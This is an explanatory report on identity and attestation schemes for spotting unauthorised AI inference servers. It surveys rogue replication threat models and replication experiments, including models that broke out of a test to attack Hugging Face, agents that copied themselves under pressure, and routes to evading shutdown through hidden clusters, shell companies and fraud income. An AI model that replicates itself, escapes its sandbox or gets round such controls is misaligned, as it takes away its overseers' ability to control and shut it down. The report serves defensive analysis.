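# Signed models, deployment identity and provenance records as a way to tell authorised AI hosting from rogue replication

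## Authorised inference servers and unauthorised copies

Model signing, deployment identity and provenance records are techniques for checking where an AI model came from and which computer is running it. They come from ordinary computer security, where a phone rejects an app update that lacks its publisher's signature and a browser checks a website's certificate before it loads the page. The hope is that a developer or cloud company could use them to tell an authorised installation of a model from one set up by a thief, or by an AI agent for itself. Telling them apart is hard because a stolen model runs on the same serving software and the same kinds of chip as an authorised one, and gives the same answers.

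### Weights, servers and replicas

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set by training and determine how the model turns input text into output. The weights are stored in files, alongside a configuration file that describes the model's structure and a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes. Together these files make up the model artefact. They do nothing until a machine, or a group of machines, loads them into memory and uses them to answer requests. This process is called inference, and the machine or group that performs it is an inference server. When someone types a question into a chatbot, an inference server receives it and sends back the answer.

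A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte, according to *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by eggsyntax on agents that copy themselves. Uploading it over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days. Running it takes at least a terabyte of fast memory, which requires several data-centre chips working together.

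As traffic to a service grows, the operator runs more copies of the model on more servers and spreads the requests among them. Engineers call each copy a replica. Software starts and stops replicas all day without anyone looking at each one.

Safety researchers also use the word "replica" for something more alarming. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, examines AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can run commands and carry out long tasks. It defines self-replication as an agent deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, application code and runtime environment. Its test involves both senses of the word. Agents had to keep an inference service balanced under changing load, where starting another copy may be what a competent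 operator would do. In a harsher scenario, an automated process kept scaling the services down to reclaim resources, which gave agents a reason to put copies elsewhere.

Authorised and unauthorised deployments start in much the same way, with a machine loading a model's weights and beginning to take requests. The difference is that an authorised deployment is an inference server running with the consent of both the model's rights holder and the hardware's owner.

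Many authorised deployments run outside the big AI companies. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, its staff first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they then used the company's own infrastructure to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the weights for download. Self-hosting also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. A scheme that treated every unfamiliar inference server as suspect would have flagged Hugging Face's investigators.

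### Rogue replication and rogue deployment

Rogue replication means AI agents copying themselves, obtaining computing power and avoiding shutdown without any human's authorisation. The evaluation group METR has analysed the threat at length. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task. An organisation may believe it has switched an agent off while copies keep using resources and taking actions that outsiders can still attribute to that organisation. No single party has the authority to shut down all the copies. The framework places the problem "at the edge" of what the deploying organisation's controls can address.

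People can also release self-copying agents on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes these "AI worms" from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and only the latter fit the definition of rogue replication. The owner of a machine that ends up hosting a copy may not be able to tell which kind it is.

Buck Shlegeris's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced a different idea, the rogue deployment, in which the developer's safety measures are absent. Those measures might include a trusted model that reviews the deployed model's work, or security controls that keep the weights from leaving the company. A server running stolen weights is a rogue deployment, and so is one that an employee starts inside the company without monitoring, even out of laziness.

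Shlegeris argues that monitoring should focus on the start of a rogue deployment. Unless an AI is vastly more capable than people, it will need many actions to cause a catastrophe, and safety measures have a chance to catch it at each one. Launching a rogue deployment, however, might take only twenty lines of Python if the AI has access to the weights. After that the AI can act without the monitor, and even ten graphics processors (GPUs) for one hour could allow thousands of unrestricted steps in search of a more lasting foothold. Shlegeris allows that the argument could fail if a few well-chosen actions were enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance if an AI poisoned the training data of its successor. Checks on servers would not prevent this, since the sabotage could take place on a properly monitored server.

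When a model's weights are public, permission is a better test of whether a copy is authorised than the presence of the developer's monitoring. The developer can no longer force anyone who downloads the weights to keep that monitoring in place, so lawful copies may lack it just as unlawful ones do.

### Four kinds of unauthorised case

A stolen-weights copy is an unauthorised server running weights that the developer never released. An intruder could copy the files of an unreleased model out of a company's data centre, load them on rented machines and train away the model's refusals. A spy on the staff could do the same, or the model itself could, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The files are large, so Shlegeris suggests that limits on how much data may leave the data centre could make the theft easy to detect. A rogue frontier system would also need somewhere to run, and *Language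 Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that the most capable models may require specialised infrastructure.

An agent doesn't have to steal an open-weights model to run an unauthorised copy of it. It might break into a university's GPU server, download GLM-5.2 and start it there without the university's knowledge. The files could be byte-for-byte identical to those on Hugging Face's investigation server. Although the developer has released the weights to the public, the university hasn't agreed to run the model on its machine.

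An internal unauthorised job is an unapproved inference job on the developer's own computers. In one of Shlegeris's examples, an agent is given 100 GPU-hours for fine-tuning (further training) and uses some of them to run a model outside the approved set-up. Outside hackers who got in but could not get the weights out might do something similar, running the model where it was and taking only its answers. In the same way, an intruder can use a company's secret signing key on the machine that holds it and leave with the signed messages. Shlegeris thinks such jobs may be much harder to prevent than theft, but easier to end because the developer knows where its data centre is and can switch it off. In a later comment on the essay, Shlegeris still rated them as probably more important than self-exfiltration for risks from misaligned agents working inside a company.

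An agent-only copy consists of an agent's program, prompts and memory, without model weights, and buys its inference from a lawful provider. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. The personality files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. A user called Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to the cloud host DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, it uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. Alice authorised this copy, but the technical steps would have been identical if BobClaw had acted without her permission.

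The essay describes this threat as less severe than the copying of weights and closer to computer viruses, but likely to arrive sooner because it takes much less skill. Schemes for identifying inference servers are least suited to this threat, because the agent's inference runs on the provider's own authorised server.

### What had happened by October 2026

Press reports of "rogue AI" during 2026 conflated several of these things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, familiar from human cybercrime. Breaking out is getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the AI. Both had happened by 9 October 2026, when Sourbut wrote. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

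OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face after gaining access to the internet during a test called ExploitGym and inferring that the company might host the solutions. In one instance, a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Other AI systems had hacked companies in tests that year, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* counted this as the only incident known by early August in which models broke out of their test environment.

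An agent can break out of one system and into another while its weights stay where its developer put them, so a check on the inference server would find an approved model on an approved machine. A server check could more plausibly catch full escape, taken literally, because the AI would have to run somewhere beyond its developer's control. Insider infiltration sounds closest to the internal unauthorised job, though an AI could also abuse a position of trust while running on a server its developer had approved.

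### Which model, which server, whose permission

Showing that a model is genuine does not show that the server running it is authorised. Identifying the model involves checking its files, or its behaviour if the files are out of reach, while identifying the server involves checking a particular machine. Establishing who permitted that server to run the model also requires evidence about people and agreements, because inspecting the files or the machine is not enough.

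| Case | Which model? | Which server? | Who permitted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen-weights copy | An unreleased model, perhaps altered | One outside the developer's control | Perhaps the hardware's owner, but not the developer |
| Open-weights copy | A public model, possibly identical to lawful copies | For example, a hacked machine | The publisher allows downloads; the machine's owner has not agreed |
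| Internal unauthorised job | Often the developer's own model | The developer's own machine | Nobody with authority over the job |
| Agent-only copy | The provider's model | The provider's own machine | The provider approved the server; nobody approved the new agent |

Only the last column marks all four as unauthorised. A legal proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), accordingly deals with permission directly. It would require every agent created by another agent, whether an exact copy or a helper with a different function, to be registered when it is created. A standing policy would set the terms in advance, because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case. To enforce this, the proposal relies on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with an unregistered copy, and on revoking the agent that made it. It offers no technical means of stopping the copy itself.

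Developers and cloud hosts see very different evidence. A developer that wants to know whether its model is running anywhere it should not be can inspect its own job queues, outgoing traffic and customer logs in detail, but it sees little of anyone else's machines. A cloud host can see the account, the payment, the load on the chips and the volume of traffic, though usually not what a customer's software is computing. It can also verify who is renting its computers through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. To a host, an agent-only copy looks like an ordinary web application that sends requests to a model provider. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts look for servers that send such requests often, that model providers look for the agents' requests, and that payment firms consider when to demand stricter identity checks. However, an agent can switch providers, and many lawful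 applications send the same kind of request.

A customer who pays for access to a model usually sees only a web address and the text that comes back. It may be possible to extract a behavioural fingerprint from that text, which is a statistical pattern that helps identify the model. The fingerprint can help the customer check whether they are getting the model they paid for, but it does not show who owns the machine. A public authority that wants to know who is responsible depends largely on what other parties record and what the law lets it demand from them.

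### Digests, signatures, certificates, logs and attestation

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function. Changing any byte of the file changes the digest, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same digest. Someone who can read a weight file can therefore check it by comparing its digest with a published one. But the check is brittle, because lawful users routinely fine-tune models and compress their weights, and both produce new files with new digests.

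The holder of a secret key can use it to create a digital signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed exactly those bytes. Developers can sign a model artefact this way, usually by signing a list of its files' digests. They can also sign a provenance record, which states where an artefact came from and what was done to it. A thief who copies a signed model gets a valid signature along with it.

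A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. Browsers use certificates to check that a website controls the address it claims, and the issuer can let a certificate expire or revoke it early. A deployment identity applies the same idea to one running server, as distinct from the model on it. The server holds its own secret key and proves that it has the key when challenged. Enrolment is the process of registering the server to receive this credential. Copying the model does not copy the credential, as long as the key is stored where a thief cannot reach it.

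Public logs guard against misuse by whoever issues the signatures or certificates. Anyone can read such a log, and its design makes it hard to alter or delete an entry unnoticed. Domain owners already watch such logs for certificates they never requested. A log of AI servers could expose false entries in the same way. A server missing from the log would be suspicious only if lawful operators had to list their servers there.

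Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence of what software a distant machine has loaded. The hardware computes a digest of the software and signs it with a protected key, and someone elsewhere compares the digest with the value they expect. Many designs rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can attest to its contents and also hide them from the machine's owner. Companies that run confidential models on rented computers want this secrecy, but it would also stop a cloud host from looking inside a server rented to run a stolen model, unless the host required satisfactory attestation as a condition of the rental.

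## Threat analysis of what an identity scheme could catch

### How one loose model could become a large population

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (METR, November 2024), describes how rogue replication might unfold. In its scenario, a model's weights first get loose because a developer publishes them, a thief takes them or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on those weights earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies, which earn more money. They spread across many hidden clusters of chips to avoid shutdown, and eventually there are enough of them to do serious damage.

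METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication. It suggested that agents could make money through business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. Agents that captured 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might find it harder to buy chips because they have no legal existence, but METR thought they could use shell companies to get past basic know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They could also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power then used for inference.

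METR thought shutdown looked impractical because the clusters would be small, scattered and hard to find. After speaking to specialists, it concluded that agents could probably keep most of their clusters hidden by using known anonymity techniques competently. Small clusters would be enough to run such agents. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, states that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model.

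METR was much less sure that rogue replication would become an important threat. The scenario requires many things to go wrong in sequence, and agents that got through every step would still be competing with people and companies that own far more hardware. A rogue population might therefore stay small but still be hard to eradicate. That possibility matters for identity schemes because cloud hosts could keep unauthorised models off most of the world's rented chips and still never find models running in somebody's office.

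### What researchers have argued since

Much of the later argument has been about whether AI systems are capable enough yet. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that loss of control would require several abilities working together over long periods, which was beyond the systems of the time. The replication results it presented were for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both now long out of date, which did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at other tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still described the newer replication and shutdown-resistance experiments as evidence of component abilities, not as a demonstration that an AI could escape control altogether. Measured replication rates have risen steeply, but surviving on a test network is much easier than surviving on one whose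 owners are looking for intruders.

Barnett's paper is more pessimistic about shutdown than METR's. It cites a RAND report that considers extreme measures against a dangerous population of agents, such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or taking down the global internet, and argues that even these might fail because some data centres have shielding. Confirming that a model is gone is also an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and nobody can prove to a suspicious rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training of dangerous models than to police inference afterwards.

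Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the struggle over shutdown as a race between two rates. A group of copies persists if

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

where the left side is how fast the agents get new copies running and the right side is how fast other people remove them. If hosts remove ten copies a day and the agents start twelve, the group grows by two a day, however many individual copies the hosts find. An identity scheme could act on both sides of this inequality. Requiring a credential before a server starts would slow down new copies, and noticing servers that lack one would speed up removal.

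Qu and colleagues concede that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer, but argue that they cannot prevent them entirely, because agents can move between providers and countries. Developers and cloud hosts therefore have reason to want several defences. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch exists, so companies are experimenting with layers of defences to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources.

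### Where a missing credential would show

Someone running a stolen model has no reason to register the server, so an identity scheme can catch very little directly. But it can give lawful operators a way to identify their servers, which lets investigators spend their time on the rest.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip-level version of this idea. The hardware would issue a signed receipt for each job, and an operator could combine the receipts to account for everything a group of chips did in a month. A company that runs weather simulations, for example, could show that its chips did no AI work. Before enrolment, a host often doesn't know which of its machines are inference servers. The receipts would help it find out, and any chip time without a receipt would be worth investigating.

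Someone might notice a missing credential at three points: when a server requests the weights, when a host rents out or inspects the machine, and when a customer connects to it.

An identity scheme has the best chance of stopping a stolen-weights copy before the thief obtains usable weights. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to servers with a valid deployment identity, so that a thief who takes the stored files can't use them. This stops working once somebody has an unencrypted copy, for instance from the memory of a lawful server. If the thief then rents from a cloud host that checks enrolment, the host could still refuse to run the model on an unenrolled machine. Customers could also insist on a credential before buying answers, but this is unlikely to help much because a rogue agent that runs the model for its own purposes has no customers.

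Anyone can download open weights, so the download won't reveal a rogue copy, and detection falls to the owner of the hardware it runs on. A university that enrols all its inference jobs might spot an unenrolled one on a hijacked GPU server. If the intruder instead takes over a machine that already serves a model lawfully, the new job may be able to use that machine's credential.

The scheme is best suited to catching unauthorised jobs inside the developer's own data centre, because the developer controls the weights, the machines and the software that schedules jobs. Without any other company's cooperation, it can require a credential for every job that loads the model and compare those jobs' total chip time with the chip time the data centre used. The scheme could still miss an agent that diverts part of an approved job's allowance, as in Shlegeris's example.

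This case has also become less hypothetical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw reasoning and private information about how the companies monitored them. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which differs slightly from Shlegeris's definition. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of their private information, so the exercise was closer to a cooperative inspection than an audit.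 Still, its findings suggest that developers have reason to build credential checks for their own data centres before anyone settles how the rest of the world should enrol.

### Why an agent-only copy passes

An agent-only copy would pass even if every inference server in the world were enrolled and no credential had ever been stolen. The server that answers its requests belongs to a lawful provider and presents a valid deployment identity. The copy's own program runs on a cheap rented machine that hosts no model, so that machine has nothing to enrol. Better server checks would not catch the copy, because the existing checks already give the correct result.

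The places to look are the customer account and the agent's behaviour. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers several ways to shut such agents down, all of which have limits. A hosting company can close the server, but only if it can tell the agent apart from the ordinary web applications around it, and some hosts offer small machines for free. A model provider can refuse the agent's requests, but the agent can split a suspicious task into innocent-looking pieces. Payment firms can freeze a card more easily than a cryptocurrency token. Security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent's software, but only until its maintainers fix them.

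The providers' position looked strong in March 2026, when the essay appeared, because only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long and few companies sold access to them. The essay predicted that this advantage would shrink as more models, including open ones, became good enough. An agent that then moved to an open model on a machine it controlled would become an open-weights copy. It would need its own inference server, so server checks would apply to it instead of provider checks.

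Qu and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how agents pay for themselves. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can buy computing and inference from services that accept cryptocurrency. At first it depends on one host, or on an account that requires proof of identity, and shutting down the host or closing the account stops the agent however much money it has. Once it can open new accounts and transfer its memory and keys to them, no single host can shut it down.

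Money may be the bigger obstacle, because an agent without a sponsor has to earn at least what it spends on inference, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, and another agent whose 2,000 blog posts earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its maker says can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent needs only one scheme that works, and these figures show that a simple one could come close to breaking even. They date from 2025 and early 2026 and probably understate what agents can earn now.

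People disagree about how soon agent-only copies will matter. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* gave even odds that they would appear by the end of 2026, and expected them to quickly fill any niche that could support a few of them, because copying takes so few resources. The essay compares them to computer viruses and cites Emotet, a family of malicious software, as an example of how costly viruses can be. Police in eight countries seized Emotet's servers and made arrests in 2021, but within a year it was spreading again.

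### What enrolment does to the number of false alarms

An invented example shows how much enrolment could help with the cases that server checks can reach. A cloud host has 100,000 inference servers, 20 of them unauthorised. Its detector flags 95% of unauthorised servers and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. It catches 19 of the 20, but it also flags about 1,000 lawful servers. Only about 2% of its flags are right, so the host's staff would have to investigate more than fifty customers for each unauthorised server they found.

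If the host exempts servers that hold a valid deployment identity and 90% of lawful servers enrol, about 10,000 lawful servers remain subject to the detector, which wrongly flags 100 of them. The 19 correct flags then make up 16% of the total. If 99% enrol, there are only 10 false flags and about 66% of all flags are correct, although the detector's error rates have not changed.

Enrolment alone would also do poorly. At 99% enrolment there would be about 1,000 unenrolled lawful servers alongside the 20 unauthorised ones, so a host that treated every missing credential as a sign of theft would be right 2% of the time, the same as with the detector alone. Combining the two works because an unauthorised server is 95 times as likely as a lawful one to trip the detector and 100 times as likely to be unenrolled. Multiplying the starting odds of about 1 to 5,000 by both figures gives odds of roughly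 2 to 1 that a server flagged on both counts is unauthorised.

All of this assumes that no unauthorised server holds a credential. If 10 of the 20 unauthorised servers have obtained one by theft, by deceiving the issuer or by taking over an enrolled machine, the host clears them along with its honest customers.

| Lawful servers enrolled | Lawful servers wrongly flagged | Correct flags if no unauthorised server is enrolled | Correct flags if 10 of the 20 are enrolled |
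|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2% | Not applicable |
| 90% | 100 | 16% | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 66% | 49% |

The fall from 66% to 49% understates the loss. The host now catches nine or ten unauthorised servers instead of 19, and it misses those whose operators were clever enough to get credentials. The staff could not tell from the flags that this had happened. If all 20 held credentials, the detector would still produce 10 flags, all false. A host could limit the damage by treating a credential as a reason to inspect a server later, and by continuing to inspect some enrolled servers at random.

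The example also assumes that the detector errs equally often on every lawful server. The lawful servers that never enrol may well be unusual ones, such as research machines, private experiments and old installations that nobody maintains. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of these unenrolled servers, about 28% of its flags would be correct at 99% enrolment.

### Who would issue and revoke the credentials

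*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, deals with credentials for agents instead of servers, but the same coverage problem arises because identity controls apply only to people who choose to adopt them. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but a privately hosted agent has no comparable issuer, and no company has a reason to vouch for agents it doesn't control. An agent without a fixed identity can cheat one business and then approach another under a new name.

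For rogue replication, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measures that don't depend on recognising the copies. An organisation can cap the number of agents it runs, the computing power they use and their total spending, and require human approval to exceed these caps. It can also choose a less capable model for the job. The caps would work on an agent-only copy that was still spending its owner's money, but would stop working once the agent had its own funds.

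Technical standards for agent credentials already exist, according to the Australian analysis, but there is no widely trusted issuer. The nearest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Nobody has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. According to the analysis, a government-funded standards body might be best placed to try, but none has taken on the task.

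Revoking a credential is harder than issuing one. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which suits short tasks but works badly for agents that run for months. Revocation is easier for inference servers inside one company's cloud, because the host is in constant contact with its machines and could decide every hour whether to renew each credential. A server on someone's own premises has no such host, so a stolen credential there might keep working until it expired.

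Issuers also have to stop one operator from collecting many identities. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, linked its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. For this reason, the Australian analysis proposes tying each agent to a verified person or organisation. A scheme for servers could similarly tie each deployment identity to an accountable operator, so that discovering one fraud would expose the rest of that operator's machines.

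### The burden on small lawful hosts

Large cloud companies could enrol thousands of machines with one software change. The lawful servers still not enrolled would belong mostly to universities, small businesses, hobbyists and organisations that keep sensitive material on their own hardware, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. With partial coverage, all the remaining suspicion would fall on these operators.

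Many servers could remain outside a voluntary identity scheme. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy servers for studying attacks, cites a survey that found 320,102 language model services reachable from the public internet, across 15 kinds of serving software. Many had no login and no encryption. *InferD* attributes this largely to software that is designed for a trusted network but relies on the operator to provide one. People who haven't set a password seem unlikely to enrol promptly, and their open machines are also attractive places for someone else to run a model.

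Even the largest providers couldn't enrol all their services with hardware evidence today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, finds that Google and Amazon sell machines with trusted execution environments but don't extend attestation to the services most customers use to reach their models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document confidential inference at all. By the survey's estimate, providers could meet an attestation requirement within two or three years by adapting what they already have. Small operators with older chips might not have suitable systems to adapt.

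In the example above, enrolment leaves an unenrolled lawful server's chance of being flagged at 1% and cuts it to zero for everyone who has enrolled. But it is likely to change how the host reacts to a flag. When 2% of flags are right, no host would suspend a customer because of one. At 66%, a busy host might suspend customers before checking with them, and ten lawful customers would lose their servers. The objection is therefore strongest against automatic penalties and much weaker against phoning the customer.

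Supporters of enrolment can reply that it needn't be expensive. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic for small and large websites alike. A cloud host could enrol its tenants' servers for them, with a simple appeal for anyone flagged by mistake. Barnett would instead restrict direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large data centres. That would raise coverage by reducing the number of independent hosts, but it would seriously burden anyone who self-hosts to protect confidential data. The proposal is part of a wider dispute over restricting access to computing power.

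Making enrolment easy for small lawful hosts also makes it easy for thieves. Let's Encrypt can keep its process simple because it certifies only that someone controls a web address. A deployment identity that excused a server from suspicion would need evidence that the operator had permission to run the model. If easier enrolment raised lawful coverage from 90% to 99% but also let in half the unauthorised servers, the share of correct flags would rise from 16% to 49%, but the number of unauthorised servers caught would fall from 19 to nine or ten.

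## Replication experiments and what a copied server looks like

Since 2025, several research teams have had AI agents try to copy themselves to another machine under controlled conditions. These experiments show what an unauthorised inference server looks like while an agent is setting it up, which is when the machine's owner can see the most signs of it. The agent could already log in to the target machine in the earliest experiments, but in later ones it had to break in or get a model working on unfamiliar hardware.

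### Copying to a machine within reach

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 AI systems, each made of a language model and an agent program that let it run commands. The team gave the systems no procedure to follow. Each had to log in to a second machine, transfer its code and weights, install any missing software, and start the model and then the agent program. A trial succeeded if both were running on the second machine and answering requests.

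Eleven of the 32 systems managed this at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Both "machines" were isolated environments on one physical server, so no weights crossed a real network. On two real machines, the target's owner would have seen a valid login, then about 28 to 246 gigabytes of incoming files (at two bytes per parameter), some software installations and two new services waiting for requests. An engineer who sets up a model on a second server produces the same sequence. A few agents also killed programs that were in their way or searched the system for anything useful, which an attentive owner might have found odd.

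Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with public weights, because a copied agent that relies on a company's remote model still depends on that company's servers. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their results about copies of an agent without its model. Those copies consist of small text files, so a host would have no weight transfer to notice.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, split replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the developer's systems, setting them up on new machines and staying there for a long time. Five leading models attempted 86 tasks. The team concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task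 groups.

Separate scores like these overstate what an agent could do in a single run. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time in each of four independent steps would complete all four only 41% of the time, and it might not get ten attempts if the first failure alerted someone. Different people would also see evidence of activity in each of the four areas. A cloud host or payment firm might notice an agent acquiring computing power, but only the developer is well placed to see its weights leaving.

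In both of these studies, researchers asked the models to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, used the load-balancing and scale-down scenarios to test whether agents would make copies without being asked. In a 2025 study, four researchers who also worked on the Shanghai report gave models control of a cluster, a group of machines under shared management software. More than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, according to a summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

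The owner of such a cluster would see an authorised account starting authorised software on the owner's own machines. If the cluster enrolled new servers automatically, each surplus copy would receive a valid deployment identity. The most useful evidence would be the number of replicas. If the traffic needs three and eight are running, somebody should ask why, although the agent may simply have balanced the load badly. The scale-down scenario comes closer to testing self-preservation, but an agent ordered to keep a service running also has an innocent reason to put copies where the automated process won't delete them.

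### Breaking in first

In May 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper on experiments that combined copying with intrusion. Each run began with one instruction to break into a named target, find its login details and install a working copy of a model there. The target was a web application with one simple security flaw. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted a replica as working once it answered requests.

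| Agent | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

The Qwen models have public weights and copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models couldn't, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A host that examined the new server after a successful Claude run would correctly identify the model as Qwen but learn nothing about Claude's part in installing it. Anthropic could see more during the break-in, because its servers were answering the agent's requests, but it would lose that visibility once the Qwen replica was running on its own.

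Many of the failed runs would also have left model files on the target machine. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 runs and copied its weights across in 27 of them, but only 16 ended with a working server. In the other 11, the target held a complete set of model files that nothing was using. Claude Opus 4.5, whose success rate was 16%, left six machines in that state and another 20 on which it had started a server that never answered. A host that looks only for working inference servers would miss all of these copies, but the machine's owner could find them by listing large files.

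Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It rented four virtual machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and agent program, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which did the same to the third machine. The chain reached the fourth machine without human help after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. One completed chain doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In a separate series of tests in isolated environments, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

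None of the three providers would have learned anything from checking its customer's identity, because Palisade had rented every machine openly and the name on the account didn't change when a machine was taken over.

### Televisions instead of data centres

Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a model could spread across cheap household devices. They published three main results in October.

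In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware. The hardware ranged from a small hobbyist board to a Mac and a gaming graphics card. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, the model was Qwen3.5-9B, and it installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary malicious software often fails on a machine its writer didn't plan for, but Qwen could read the error messages and try again.

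For the second experiment, the researchers themselves split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 100-word answer would take nearly six minutes.

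The third test was closest to replication. Zhou and Freeman built a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and put a self-copying program on one of them. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the imitation devices had an open port that required no login, and they were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes both limits and adds that Zhou and Freeman treated the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

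The copies ran an 8-billion-parameter model, but a much larger model on a separate server directed them, so anyone who found that server and switched it off would have stopped the spread. A real replicator of this kind would have to run its directing model on the devices it infected.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models could do this soon. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026), the calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. Open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters had gained about 13.7 points a year. If that continued, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The trend fits past scores closely, but the index measures general ability, not success at replication, so a small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still fail the eight-machine test.

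Part of the forecast had arguably come true before it was published. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion limit, completed Palisade's chain in May. Palisade's targets had data-centre chips that run ordinary serving software well, which probably explains why a small model could finish there while small models failed on Anthropic's imitation devices. The forecast is therefore mainly about cheap hardware. A direct test would have a small model repeat the experiment with no larger model directing it.

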